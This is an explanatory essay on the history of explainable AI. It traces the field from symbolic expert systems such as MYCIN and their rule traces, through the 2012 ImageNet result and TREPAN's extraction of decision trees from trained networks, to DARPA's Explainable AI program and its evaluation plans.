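# Explainable AI and the symbolic AI tradition

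## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the demand for explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its work since the mid-2010s concerns neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples and whose workings are hard for people to follow. The wish for machines that give reasons goes back to symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote out the reasoning themselves, and much of what people now expect of an explanation comes from that tradition.

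Symbolic AI, the older kind, consists of programs that apply explicit rules or logic to symbols standing for things people can name, such as a fever or a platoon. Its best-known products were expert systems, which gave advice in a narrow field using rules that programmers wrote with human specialists. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number, called a weight, that the network learns from examples. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers of these units, has dominated AI since the 2010s and produced today's chatbots and image generators. The research tradition behind it is called connectionism.

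### One task, two methods

*Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, compares symbolic AI and neural networks on the small task of telling photographs of cats from photographs of giraffes.

A symbolic researcher starts from her knowledge that giraffes have longer necks for their size than cats. She writes a procedure that measures how much of an animal's body the neck takes up, and runs it on labelled photographs. In the article's illustrative figures, the neck exceeds 30% of the body in 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. She therefore writes a rule that answers "giraffe" when the neck exceeds 30% and "cat" otherwise. On new photographs, the rule is right 93% of the time.

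A connectionist researcher does not choose the neck, or any other feature. He feeds the network the pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, the input size of the network that won a famous contest in 2012, amounts to 150,528 numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

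output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Units in the first layer process pixels, units in later layers process the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "giraffe". The weights start as small random numbers, so the first answers are useless. In each round of training, the network processes a batch of labelled photographs, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network sorts new photographs well, even though nobody has given it a rule about necks.

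If someone asks why the program classified a particular photograph as a giraffe, the answer is that the neck takes up 41% of the body and the rule counts anything over 30% as a giraffe. This answer needs no further interpretation because people named "neck" and "body" before the program ran. As Berkouk and colleagues put it, the quantities in a symbolic program make sense to its developer, and the operations on them express a theory the developer already held.

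An equally complete record exists for the network. Anyone with the file can print every multiplication and addition that led from the pixels to the score. The printout is a very long stretch of arithmetic on unnamed quantities, and no line of it corresponds to a statement about animals. People call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its working, even when nothing about it is secret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) describes this as a trade-off of the method. The network stores the features it has learned in its weights, which makes it more powerful in practice but leaves its representation unreadable.

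The comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because it skips most of the difficulty, which is getting the length of a neck from a grid of pixels. The team that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2011 followed the symbolic researcher's three stages (extract features, build a classifier on them, test it), but its features were patterns that persist when size and position change, and its classifier relied on sophisticated statistics. Its designers could say why each stage was there, but that falls some way short of explaining a label with a sentence about necks. Large sets of rules can also be hard to explain. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on public administrations that could not explain the results of plain rules for calculating allowances, because decades of changes in the law had accumulated in the code.

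### What counts as an explanation

The neck rule is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read directly. *Explainable AI*, an undated overview by the engineers' association IEEE, lists other examples: short rule lists, shallow decision trees, and regressions with a modest number of variables. The network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Such a method might alter the giraffe photograph in many small ways, record how the score changes, and mark the regions that mattered most, perhaps the neck. Because this calculation is separate from the network's own, it can be wrong about what the network computed. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. IEEE names the lack of it as the central risk of post-hoc methods, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation can create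 unwarranted confidence in the model.

Explanations also differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than fifty earlier surveys, call an explanation local if it accounts for a single output and global if it accounts for the whole model. The distinction hardly matters for the neck rule, because the same rule decides every photograph, but it matters a good deal for the network, because a reader can learn little about the next photograph from the regions marked in one. A global account of the network requires another method, such as training a small decision tree to imitate its answers. The tree is readable, but how faithful it is depends on how often, and where, its answers differ from the network's.

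Emmert-Streib and colleagues found no definition of explainable AI that everyone accepts, and noted that many authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. The IEEE overview, however, uses "interpretability" only for the stronger property of having a mechanism that a person can inspect. Schwalbe and Finzel add that an interpretable model explains itself only if its structure is not too complex for the person reading it, which rules out a decision tree with ten thousand branches.

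### Expert systems and the first "XAI"

Both traditions are older than the name "artificial intelligence". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, and in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images. According to *Neurons spike back*, a history of the rivalry by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term in 1956 to set their own program of rules and logic against this line of work. Their approach dominated the field for the next three decades. Between 1964 and 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer Perceptron cannot compute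 "exclusive or", a simple logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and neural networks lost their funding.

Schwalbe and Finzel trace the idea of an AI system that people could understand to McCarthy's 1958 proposal to state knowledge in a formal language and have a separate procedure use it to solve problems. Expert systems put a similar design into use in the 1970s and 1980s. A knowledge base held rules of the form "if fever, then look for infection", and an inference engine determined which rule to apply and when. MYCIN, with some 600 rules, diagnosed blood infections and could explain its advice to doctors; XCON (1980) configured computers for customers of the manufacturer DEC; DELTA (1984) identified faults in locomotives. The market for expert systems was thriving by the mid-1980s but then collapsed. Cardon and colleagues attribute the collapse to the systems'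 complexity and limited performance, and to the costly special workstations that vendors had to sell with them just as ordinary computers were getting cheap. Schwalbe and Finzel identify a more basic problem, which is that specialists could not easily turn their knowledge into rules because much of it is implicit.

The abbreviation XAI dates from after this decline and was first used for a military training game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described Full Spectrum Command, in which a trainee played a US Army captain commanding about 120 soldiers in urban combat. The software turned the captain's orders into movements by splitting them into smaller tasks. "Clear building" became "secure building perimeter" and "assault building", and the assault was split into floors and then rooms. This made it hard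 to connect a soldier's movements to the original order, and trainees could blame the software for their own mistakes. The program therefore logged every step. In the review after a mission, the trainee could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon, such as what its mission was and how far it had got. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from the log.

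The designers took the idea from MYCIN and a few later explanation systems, and they acknowledged their system's limits. They had removed the questions about smaller units, partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The system also could not tell a trainee why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault, because its task knowledge contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. It could give a reasoning trace, the record of the rules it had applied, but not a justification, the reason a rule is correct. The Army's 2003 evaluation of the game did not mention the explanations, so it remained unclear whether they taught anyone anything.

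### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Meanwhile, neural networks had come back. In 1986 researchers showed that backpropagation could train networks of several layers, which answered Minsky and Papert's criticism, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs used such a network to read handwritten zip codes. From about 1995 to 2007 neural networks were out of favour again. Rival learning methods had a mathematical guarantee that training would find the best solution available to the model, and neural networks did not. According to Cardon and colleagues, LeCun replied that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory is at fault.

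The turn came with the ImageNet contest, which asked programs to assign photographs to 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Cardon and colleagues open their history with an anonymous computer vision researcher who, in March 2018, recalled the October 2012 conference where the results came out. The leading entries had error rates of around 27%. Geoffrey Hinton, an outsider to the field, had entered a network trained by his student Alex Krizhevsky, and its error rate was 17%. The specialists in the room were "floored", because the network had made about ten years of their fine-tuning worthless. When one of them asked whether the model still worked if the image moved, the student did not understand the question, and LeCun got up to answer it. The researcher describes the losers as people who believed that "you have to know how to explain why you put the branches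 like that", and calls the model that beat them a "big black box".

This is one man's memory after more than five years, and the historians drew on only three interviews, all with French scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks. Some of his numbers are wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry, counting an error when the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. Their error rate on the 2010 edition of the test was 17.0%. The network had 60 million weights, not the 100 million he remembered. But the written record supports his account of the field's attitude. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the ground that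 it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They were also on the winning side, but their account is specific and matches his.

The vision researchers wanted an explanation of the design that one specialist could give another. That differs from a program's explanation of one output to its user, and the later explainable AI movement took on both demands without always distinguishing them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors often justified their design by its results. For example, depth seemed important because the network did worse when they removed any one of its five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns.

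*CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), a press release from the Computer History Museum, says that very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards. This is a loose description, but the direction is right. Explanation became a large research field about four years after AlexNet, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable AI program and European data protection law was about to give people rights to information about automated decisions. Berkouk and colleagues counted more than 15,000 papers containing the phrase "Explainable AI" since 2016. They also judged, as of July 2025, that none of the methods had scientific consensus.

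### Two camps, many mixtures

Cardon and colleagues mapped the hundred most cited authors in some 27,000 publications on artificial intelligence and found two clusters, one symbolic and one connectionist. The camps were real as communities of people, but Berkouk and colleagues stress that they are ideal types when used to describe techniques. Actual systems mix the two. The 30% in the neck rule came from data, and later expert systems attached probabilities to their rules. The 2012 network had human assumptions built into it, for example that neighbouring pixels belong together, and it learned from labels that people had attached by hand. Some researchers want to combine the approaches on purpose. In a 2017 debate with LeCun, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for hybrids and counted poor transparency among the weaknesses of deep learning.

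Grouping a technique with symbolic AI does not settle whether people can understand how it works. Berkouk and colleagues group support vector machines, a statistical method that was the main rival to neural networks in the 2000s, with symbolic AI, while Emmert-Streib and colleagues list them among the black boxes.

There are five main positions on whether and how AI systems should be explained to people. The builders of expert systems held that a program should show the reasoning it used. The explainable AI program of 2016 and its successors keep the high-performing learned model and add explanations to it. Others argue that, for decisions with serious consequences, developers should instead use models that people can read. Some deep learning researchers reject the demand for explanation and think trust in a system should be based on tests of its performance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability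 study a trained network's internal activity to work out what it computes, so that an explanation would be based on the mechanism itself.

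## The symbolic view: explaining by showing the reasoning used

The builders of expert systems held that a program has explained its answer once it has shown the user the knowledge and steps that produced it. On this view, if a program works by applying rules that specialists wrote, the list of rules it applied is most of the explanation, and the program only has to print the list in language the user can read. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that when a program's rules adequately show why it took an action, printing those rules can be enough to explain the action.

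The view's main attraction is that the text the user reads and the instructions the machine follows come from the same stored rule. No second model is needed to produce the explanation, so the problem of faithfulness largely disappears. The rules also use the vocabulary of the user's profession, so a user who disagrees can point to the step that is wrong. A doctor who reads that the program treated a sample as coming from a sterile site, and who knows that it did not, can discard the conclusion without knowing anything about programming. The program does not have to think like a doctor for this to work. Scott and colleagues asked only that it use the same or similar knowledge as an expert to reach the same or similar answers.

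MYCIN, a program begun at Stanford in 1972, did the most to establish the view. It diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. In *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected about a decade of the project's papers and added their own account of what had worked.

### Rules and certainty factors

A MYCIN rule consists of one or more conditions and a conclusion. Under Rule 009, for example, a bacterium that is Gram-negative and spherical belongs to the genus *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. The program had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

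The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which Shortliffe defines in *Details of the Consultation System* as a number between −1 and +1 that gives the degree of belief in a statement. A value of +1 means the statement is known to be correct, −1 means it is effectively disproved, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it balances. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an unsigned chapter of the 1984 book, the designers needed such a number because the doctors who supplied the rules spoke of findings that "suggest" a conclusion or lend credence to it.

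A rule's factor applies in full only if all the rule's conditions are certain. Otherwise the program multiplies the factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The conclusion then gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the program treats it as false and does not apply the rule.

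Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one rule gives it a certainty *X* and another a certainty *Y*, both positive, the program combines them as

combined certainty = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

Two rules with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined certainty of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule adds half of the 0.4 remaining between the first rule's certainty and 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

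Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first the program totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just below the program's threshold for considering it. From about 1977 the program divided the sum of the two factors, *X* and *Y*, by 1 − min(|*X*|, |*Y*|), which keeps the same hypothesis above 0.99.

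The repair was pragmatic, as was much of the scheme. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended a representation based on probability theory instead. The factors also reflected more than likelihood. One rule had the program treat burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. A doctor who read the rule saw the number but not the reason for it. So even when a printed rule is exactly what the program used, a reader may not be able to tell what its number means.

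### A consultation with WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, determining it became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. As it worked, it built a "history tree" that placed each goal below the rule that had made it necessary and recorded which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

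Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program spells out how it has interpreted the command, replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and displays Rule 037, separating the conditions already settled from those still open. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule lets the program conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

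If the doctor enters WHY a second time, the program explains why the category matters by moving one level up the tree. It needs the category to find the organism's identity with Rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of its category. By repeating the command, the doctor can trace any question back to the goal of the consultation.

The doctor uses the HOW command to move down the tree. Each condition on the screen has a number, and the doctor types HOW 1.3 to learn how the program established that the organism is facultative. The program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the doctor types HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered, 11.

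Once the program had given its advice, the doctor could also type questions in English. When asked how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, the program listed three rules with the running total of certainty after each (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74) and added that the doctor had suggested *E. coli* earlier with a certainty of 0.3. The program could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. It had ruled out streptococcus because only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion, and that rule requires a spherical organism, whereas this one was a rod. In another case it had not applied Rule 112 because doing so would have made the reasoning circular, and it offered to print the circle. Finding the identity required an earlier organism that might be the same, which required the response to oxygen, which required the category, which, through Rule 112, required the identity.

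The program produced its English from templates. The designers had built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and written a sentence pattern for each function, so the program could print a new rule in English as soon as someone had added it. It interpreted the doctor's questions much more roughly, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns. Scott and colleagues themselves call these techniques crude.

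To explain its own procedure, such as why it had tried one rule and skipped another, the program used a separate routine for each type of question, which the programmers had written from their own knowledge of the procedure. These explanations were less certain to be faithful because the program did not read the code that selected and applied the rules. If a programmer changed the procedure but forgot to update the routine, the program would give false explanations. For the medical content of an answer, however, the user saw the rule that the program had actually applied.

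### From a debugging aid to a requirement

In 2019 Clancey recalled that the expert system projects of the 1970s treated explanation as an "obvious design requirement". But in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an unsigned chapter of the 1984 book, the MYCIN group wrote that although explanation was an early goal, it would be misleading to call it a primary focus of the original conception. They also wrote that nobody could remember when the idea first came up.

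MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging tool. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that a doctor who read the same rule in English would understand, at least in part, why the program was asking a question. They wrote code to translate the rules, and these translations were the only explanation MYCIN offered when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

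In the same year Gorry published an essay that the Stanford team later called a landmark. His group at MIT had written a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a mathematical method for choosing between actions. The program made good decisions, but he doubted that this would make such a program useful to doctors. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain its actions, and "this explanation must be in terms that the physician can understand". It had to identify the facts and steps of a deduction so that an expert could correct them, and users had to be able to find out easily what it knew about a subject. Gorry was thinking of the experts who help build a system. The Stanford group extended his requirement to the doctors who would use one, and concluded that the RULE command did not meet it.

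Over the next two years explanation became a major part of the project. Randall Davis was developing TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical specialists find mistakes in MYCIN's rules and add new rules. He replaced RULE with WHY, added the history tree so that the user could follow the whole chain up to the top goal, and wrote HOW so that the user could follow it down. Carlisle Scott, who needed a master's project, took over the part that answered questions in English. The explanation facility was essentially complete by late 1976. The group also built it into EMYCIN, a tool for constructing expert systems in other fields.

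Evidence that doctors wanted such explanations came later, in a survey Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981 as *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*. Doctors rated fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, at 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14. The demands that the program never make an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. The survey's report counts 146 doctors, although the MYCIN group elsewhere gives the number as 200. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were at or affiliated with the medical school, where 41% of those who received the questionnaire returned it.

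Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. Their data do not quite support this. The only two survey items about accuracy were demands for perfection, which doctors do not expect of a human consultant either, and no item was about whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist. The survey therefore cannot show how doctors would trade accuracy against explanation. It also recorded what doctors said they wanted from systems that few of them had used. Teach and Shortliffe, the latter of whom had built MYCIN, conceded that they could not generalise with certainty to doctors nationwide. The survey does establish that explanation mattered a great deal to this group, and that the ranking of demands barely changed among those who answered again after the course.

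By 1984 the MYCIN group had given five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users both have to understand what a system contains to maintain it and use it well. Builders add rules a few at a time and need to see where a new one goes wrong. Users who learn something from a program are likely to come back to it. People accept a system more readily if they have followed its reasoning on several cases and found it sensible. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they have to understand a recommendation, and sometimes be persuaded by it, before they act on it.

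These reasons differ because a programmer hunting for a faulty rule needs an accurate record, whereas an explanation can persuade a doctor without being accurate. In MYCIN the difference mattered little in practice, since the same printed rule served both purposes. It becomes important when a separate method produces the explanation.

The demand soon spread beyond Stanford. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* says that most physicians will not accept a program that only collects data and prints an answer, and notes that many proposals for new expert systems at least mentioned explanation. The two commands also became textbook material. In *Knowledge Representation Issues*, part of an online AI textbook, a program asks about a switch to work out whether a lamp is lit. Each time the student types "why", the explanation moves up one rule, until the program answers "Because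 that is what you asked me!"

Expert systems thus left a fairly definite idea of what an explanation is. It concerns the case at hand, cites facts the user recognises, shows the steps from those facts to the answer, and lets the user ask further questions about any step. Neural networks provided none of this when they took over the field, and people who call them black boxes are largely complaining that they lack what MYCIN had. MYCIN itself fell short of this standard in at least one respect, because it could not explain why a rule was correct.

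### The argument since 2017

Clancey (2019), speaking to a conference panel on human factors, applied the old standard of explanation to programs that millions of people use. He complained that he could not ask the iPhone's Maps program simple questions about the journey, or have it review how much time a change of route had saved so that he would know whether to trust it next time. Netflix could not explain how its suggestions related to his having watched *AlphaGo*. He called both programs "primitive" beside the best expert systems of the 1970s. He thought the lack of explanations hurt their programmers too, because his own group had used MYCIN's explanations every day to refine its models.

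Clancey helped write MYCIN's explanation facility, and his complaint rests on only two consumer products. It is also partly out of date, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for its reasons and get a fluent reply, although fluency is not evidence that the reply matches the computation. Clancey acknowledged that explanation has limits, telling the panel that an explanation module would not have kept the Boeing 737 Max 8 from crashing.

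Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system opaque if it gives no insight into its mechanism, and interpretable if users can analyse the mechanism mathematically, which is a wider sense than "simple enough to read". A comprehensible system outputs symbols from which users can build their own explanation. For a photograph of a giraffe, it might print "long neck, patched coat" next to the label. But the user still has to supply the step from those words to "giraffe", and two users may supply different ones. Doran and colleagues therefore reserve "truly explainable" for systems in which automated reasoning produces the explanation and no person has to complete it. MYCIN comes close to this definition because its Rule 037 contains the step from the findings to the family of bacteria.

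In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues accuse the explainable AI movement of evading the problem by redefining "explanation". They argue that its methods do not show how a system arrived at its output, but produce a rationale afterwards that need be neither the actual reason nor causally related to it. There is some historical support for this charge, because the Army training game that introduced the name XAI drew its answers from its own log. However, "explanation" never had a single settled meaning to abandon, and their own paper treats it as a label for many different things.

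Nirenburg and colleagues argue for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, rather than a return to pure rules. They reason that people need explanations for only some of what a machine does. A learned model can handle a robot's balance, for example, because people don't ask how the robot stays upright. Interpretation, reasoning and decisions do need explaining, so designers should use explicit knowledge for them. Large language models may help wherever a task needs no explanation or an error would do no damage.

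In their demonstration, two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, look for keys that a man has lost in his apartment. The vehicle's program translates his request into a formal language, opens a plan for lost objects and checks what the plan requires. It has the type of object but lacks a description of the keys and the place he last saw them, so it asks him for both. On-screen panels show the program's interpretation, agenda and reasoning in English as it runs. This is a modern version of MYCIN's idea, and the reason for each question is as easy to find as it was with the WHY command. The paper reports no test with users, and it asserts without showing that generative AI "will remain" unexplainable.

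The difficulty for this design is where the symbols come from. In MYCIN, a line of HOW questions could end with "You said so" because a person had looked through the microscope and typed in what she saw. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network often supplies this input instead. The robot can explain that it stopped searching because it had found the keys, but its reasoning trace cannot explain why a patch of the camera image counted as keys. If the network was wrong, the trace will show valid reasoning from a false premise. This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. Much of what the man might want explained about the search for the keys is planning, whereas nearly all the difficulty in reading an X-ray is in recognizing what the image shows. Nirenburg and colleagues accept that X-ray programs can be useful without explanations, provided that they only assist and that the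 doctors understand how reliable they are and where they fail. For those programs, they rely on knowledge of performance, which deep learning researchers also propose in place of explanation.

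## The explainable AI program: adding explanations to learned models

Nirenburg and colleagues would leave the neural network unexplained and use a symbolic program beside it to provide explanations. Other researchers want to explain the network itself. In their view, developers can train whichever model performs best and then add a method for explaining the model's individual answers to users. DARPA built its Explainable AI program on this idea, which goes back to the 1980s. Early methods tried to convert a trained network into the kind of rules that MYCIN printed.

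### Turning a network back into rules

Stephen Gallant described one such approach in 1988. To the user, his connectionist expert systems worked much like MYCIN, but they drew conclusions with a network that had learned from example cases. When the user asked for a reason, the program derived an if-then rule from the network's weights. For example, a unit might have three inputs with weights 5, 2 and 1, and output yes when the weighted sum is more than zero. Each input is +1 if a finding is present and −1 if it is absent. If the first finding is present, the sum is positive whatever the other two inputs are, because 5 is more than 2 + 1. The program can therefore print a rule that has that finding as its only condition and holds for the network, even though nobody wrote the rule.

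This works less well for larger networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik group Gallant's later work with methods that treat every inner unit as a yes-or-no switch and produce only rules whose conditions must all hold. In Craven and Shavlik's earlier tests, such methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Their own program, TREPAN, was the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (1996). It runs cases through the network, records the answers, and builds a decision tree that matches those answers as often as possible, without looking at the network's weights.

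TREPAN starts by having the network classify all the training examples. It uses these answers in place of the correct ones, because the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too. It then grows the tree one question at a time, always at the point where a new question could do most to bring the tree into line with the network. To find that point, it calculates for each unfinished branch

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

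where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which tree and network already agree. A branch that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 80% of them has a priority of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. It comes before a branch that receives 10% and agrees on half, which has a priority of 0.05.

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper, because every question divides the data. TREPAN invents more examples. It keeps the answers that lead to the branch fixed, fills in the other features at random according to how often each value occurs in the training data, and uses the network to classify the result. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 real or invented cases to choose each question. It first finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates the network's classes, then tries adding conditions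 to form questions such as "are at least two of these three findings present?". A branch ends when the network very probably puts nearly all the cases there in one class. The tree stops growing at 15 questions so that people can still read it.

Craven and Shavlik define a tree's fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which it gives the same answer as the network. On records of 303 heart patients, fidelity was 94.1%. The network was correct for 84.5% of the patients, the extracted tree for 81.8%, and a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data for 71.0%. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, the standard program's trees needed 155 questions on average, while TREPAN's needed 10. The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly learned ones on all four tasks, although on one the difference was not statistically significant.

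These are good results for small networks with one inner layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik judged how readable the trees were by counting questions and symbols, without asking anyone to read them. Fidelity in their sense is also weaker than faithfulness, because it measures whether the tree and the network produce the same outputs, not whether they reach them in the same way. A tree could match the network on every test case and still use findings that play no part in the network's calculation. TREPAN also fills in each feature separately, so some of its invented patients may have combinations of features that no doctor would ever see, yet the network's outputs for these patients help shape the tree.

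### DARPA's program and its users

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August. The call presents the problem of explanation as partly a result of AI's success. Symbolic systems could explain themselves with a trace, but they were too expensive to build and could not cope with the complexity of the real world. Learned models worked better but were harder to explain. The call cites earlier work on explanation, including papers on MYCIN and on the Army training game.

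DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. David Gunning, the program's manager, showed applicants a graph of it the next day. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), put deep learning at the accurate and unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. The graph contains no data, and Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional". Researchers who favour readable models dispute that this tension exists for many practical tasks. But the assumption shaped the program, which aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high.

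Gunning's slides also list six questions that a user might ask. Doctors could already ask MYCIN two of these, why the system did something and why it did not do something else. The others are when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error. A trace of one decision does not answer these, because the answers depend on how the system behaves over many cases.

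The intended user was someone who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to follow up, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous aircraft. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that this person is an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. An explanation only had to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. It did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, whereas the MYCIN group had counted persuasion among the purposes of explanation.

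### Three ways to make a learned model explainable

The call describes three strategies, which it offers as examples and not as a complete list.

Deep explanation changes the neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns features people can name. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a Raytheon BBN system whose developers matched individual units to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units are active, the system can report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Another form of deep explanation trains a second network to write explanations, much as networks write captions for photographs. This is easier to build, but the second network does not have to identify the features the first one used, so its explanations may describe the photograph accurately without giving the actual basis for the first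 network's decision.

The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the black box with a model whose structure is easier to read. The call's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are short lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached, and models of cause and effect. DARPA thus also funded work that fits the opposing view that serious decisions should be made without black boxes.

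In model induction, researchers use a separate method to experiment with a finished model and infer a simpler one that approximates it. The call's example is a newer method, LIME, but TREPAN did this two decades earlier. Model induction is attractive because it can explain almost any model, including one whose owner reveals only its answers. But the call also suggests that richer methods might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, and it does not say how a user would tell whether such an explanation is true.

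DARPA selected eleven teams to build explainable systems. Gunning had expected each to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It had to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation, develop a model to predict how effective an explanation would be, and advise on measurement. According to the team, a good explanation improves users' mental models, their ideas of how the system works. Better mental models help users perform their tasks and trust the system only when it deserves trust.

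Following this account, the teams were to measure how satisfied users were with an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do in new situations, how well they performed the task, and whether they knew when to rely on the system. They were to compare four conditions: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a leading system that could not produce explanations. The last comparison would show whether a team had given up accuracy to get explanations.

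This was a much more demanding test than MYCIN's builders had set themselves, but it did not measure faithfulness separately. Predicting the system's behaviour is a partial substitute, since a user with a false picture of the system should predict it badly, but users may also learn to predict a system just by watching its answers. DARPA had planned for a government evaluator to set common problems for all the teams in the second phase. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator selected together, which can make it harder to compare results between teams.

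### Three waves of AI

Gunning's slides from about late 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, divide AI into three waves. First-wave systems, such as MYCIN, used symbolic reasoning. They could reason but not learn, and they handled uncertainty poorly. Second-wave models use statistical learning and classify and predict well, but according to the slides they have "minimal reasoning ability" and no grasp of context. Future third-wave systems would construct explanatory models of real-world phenomena, and would learn and reason as they met new situations. DARPA's web page for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, names XAI as one of a handful of programs expected to make such systems possible.

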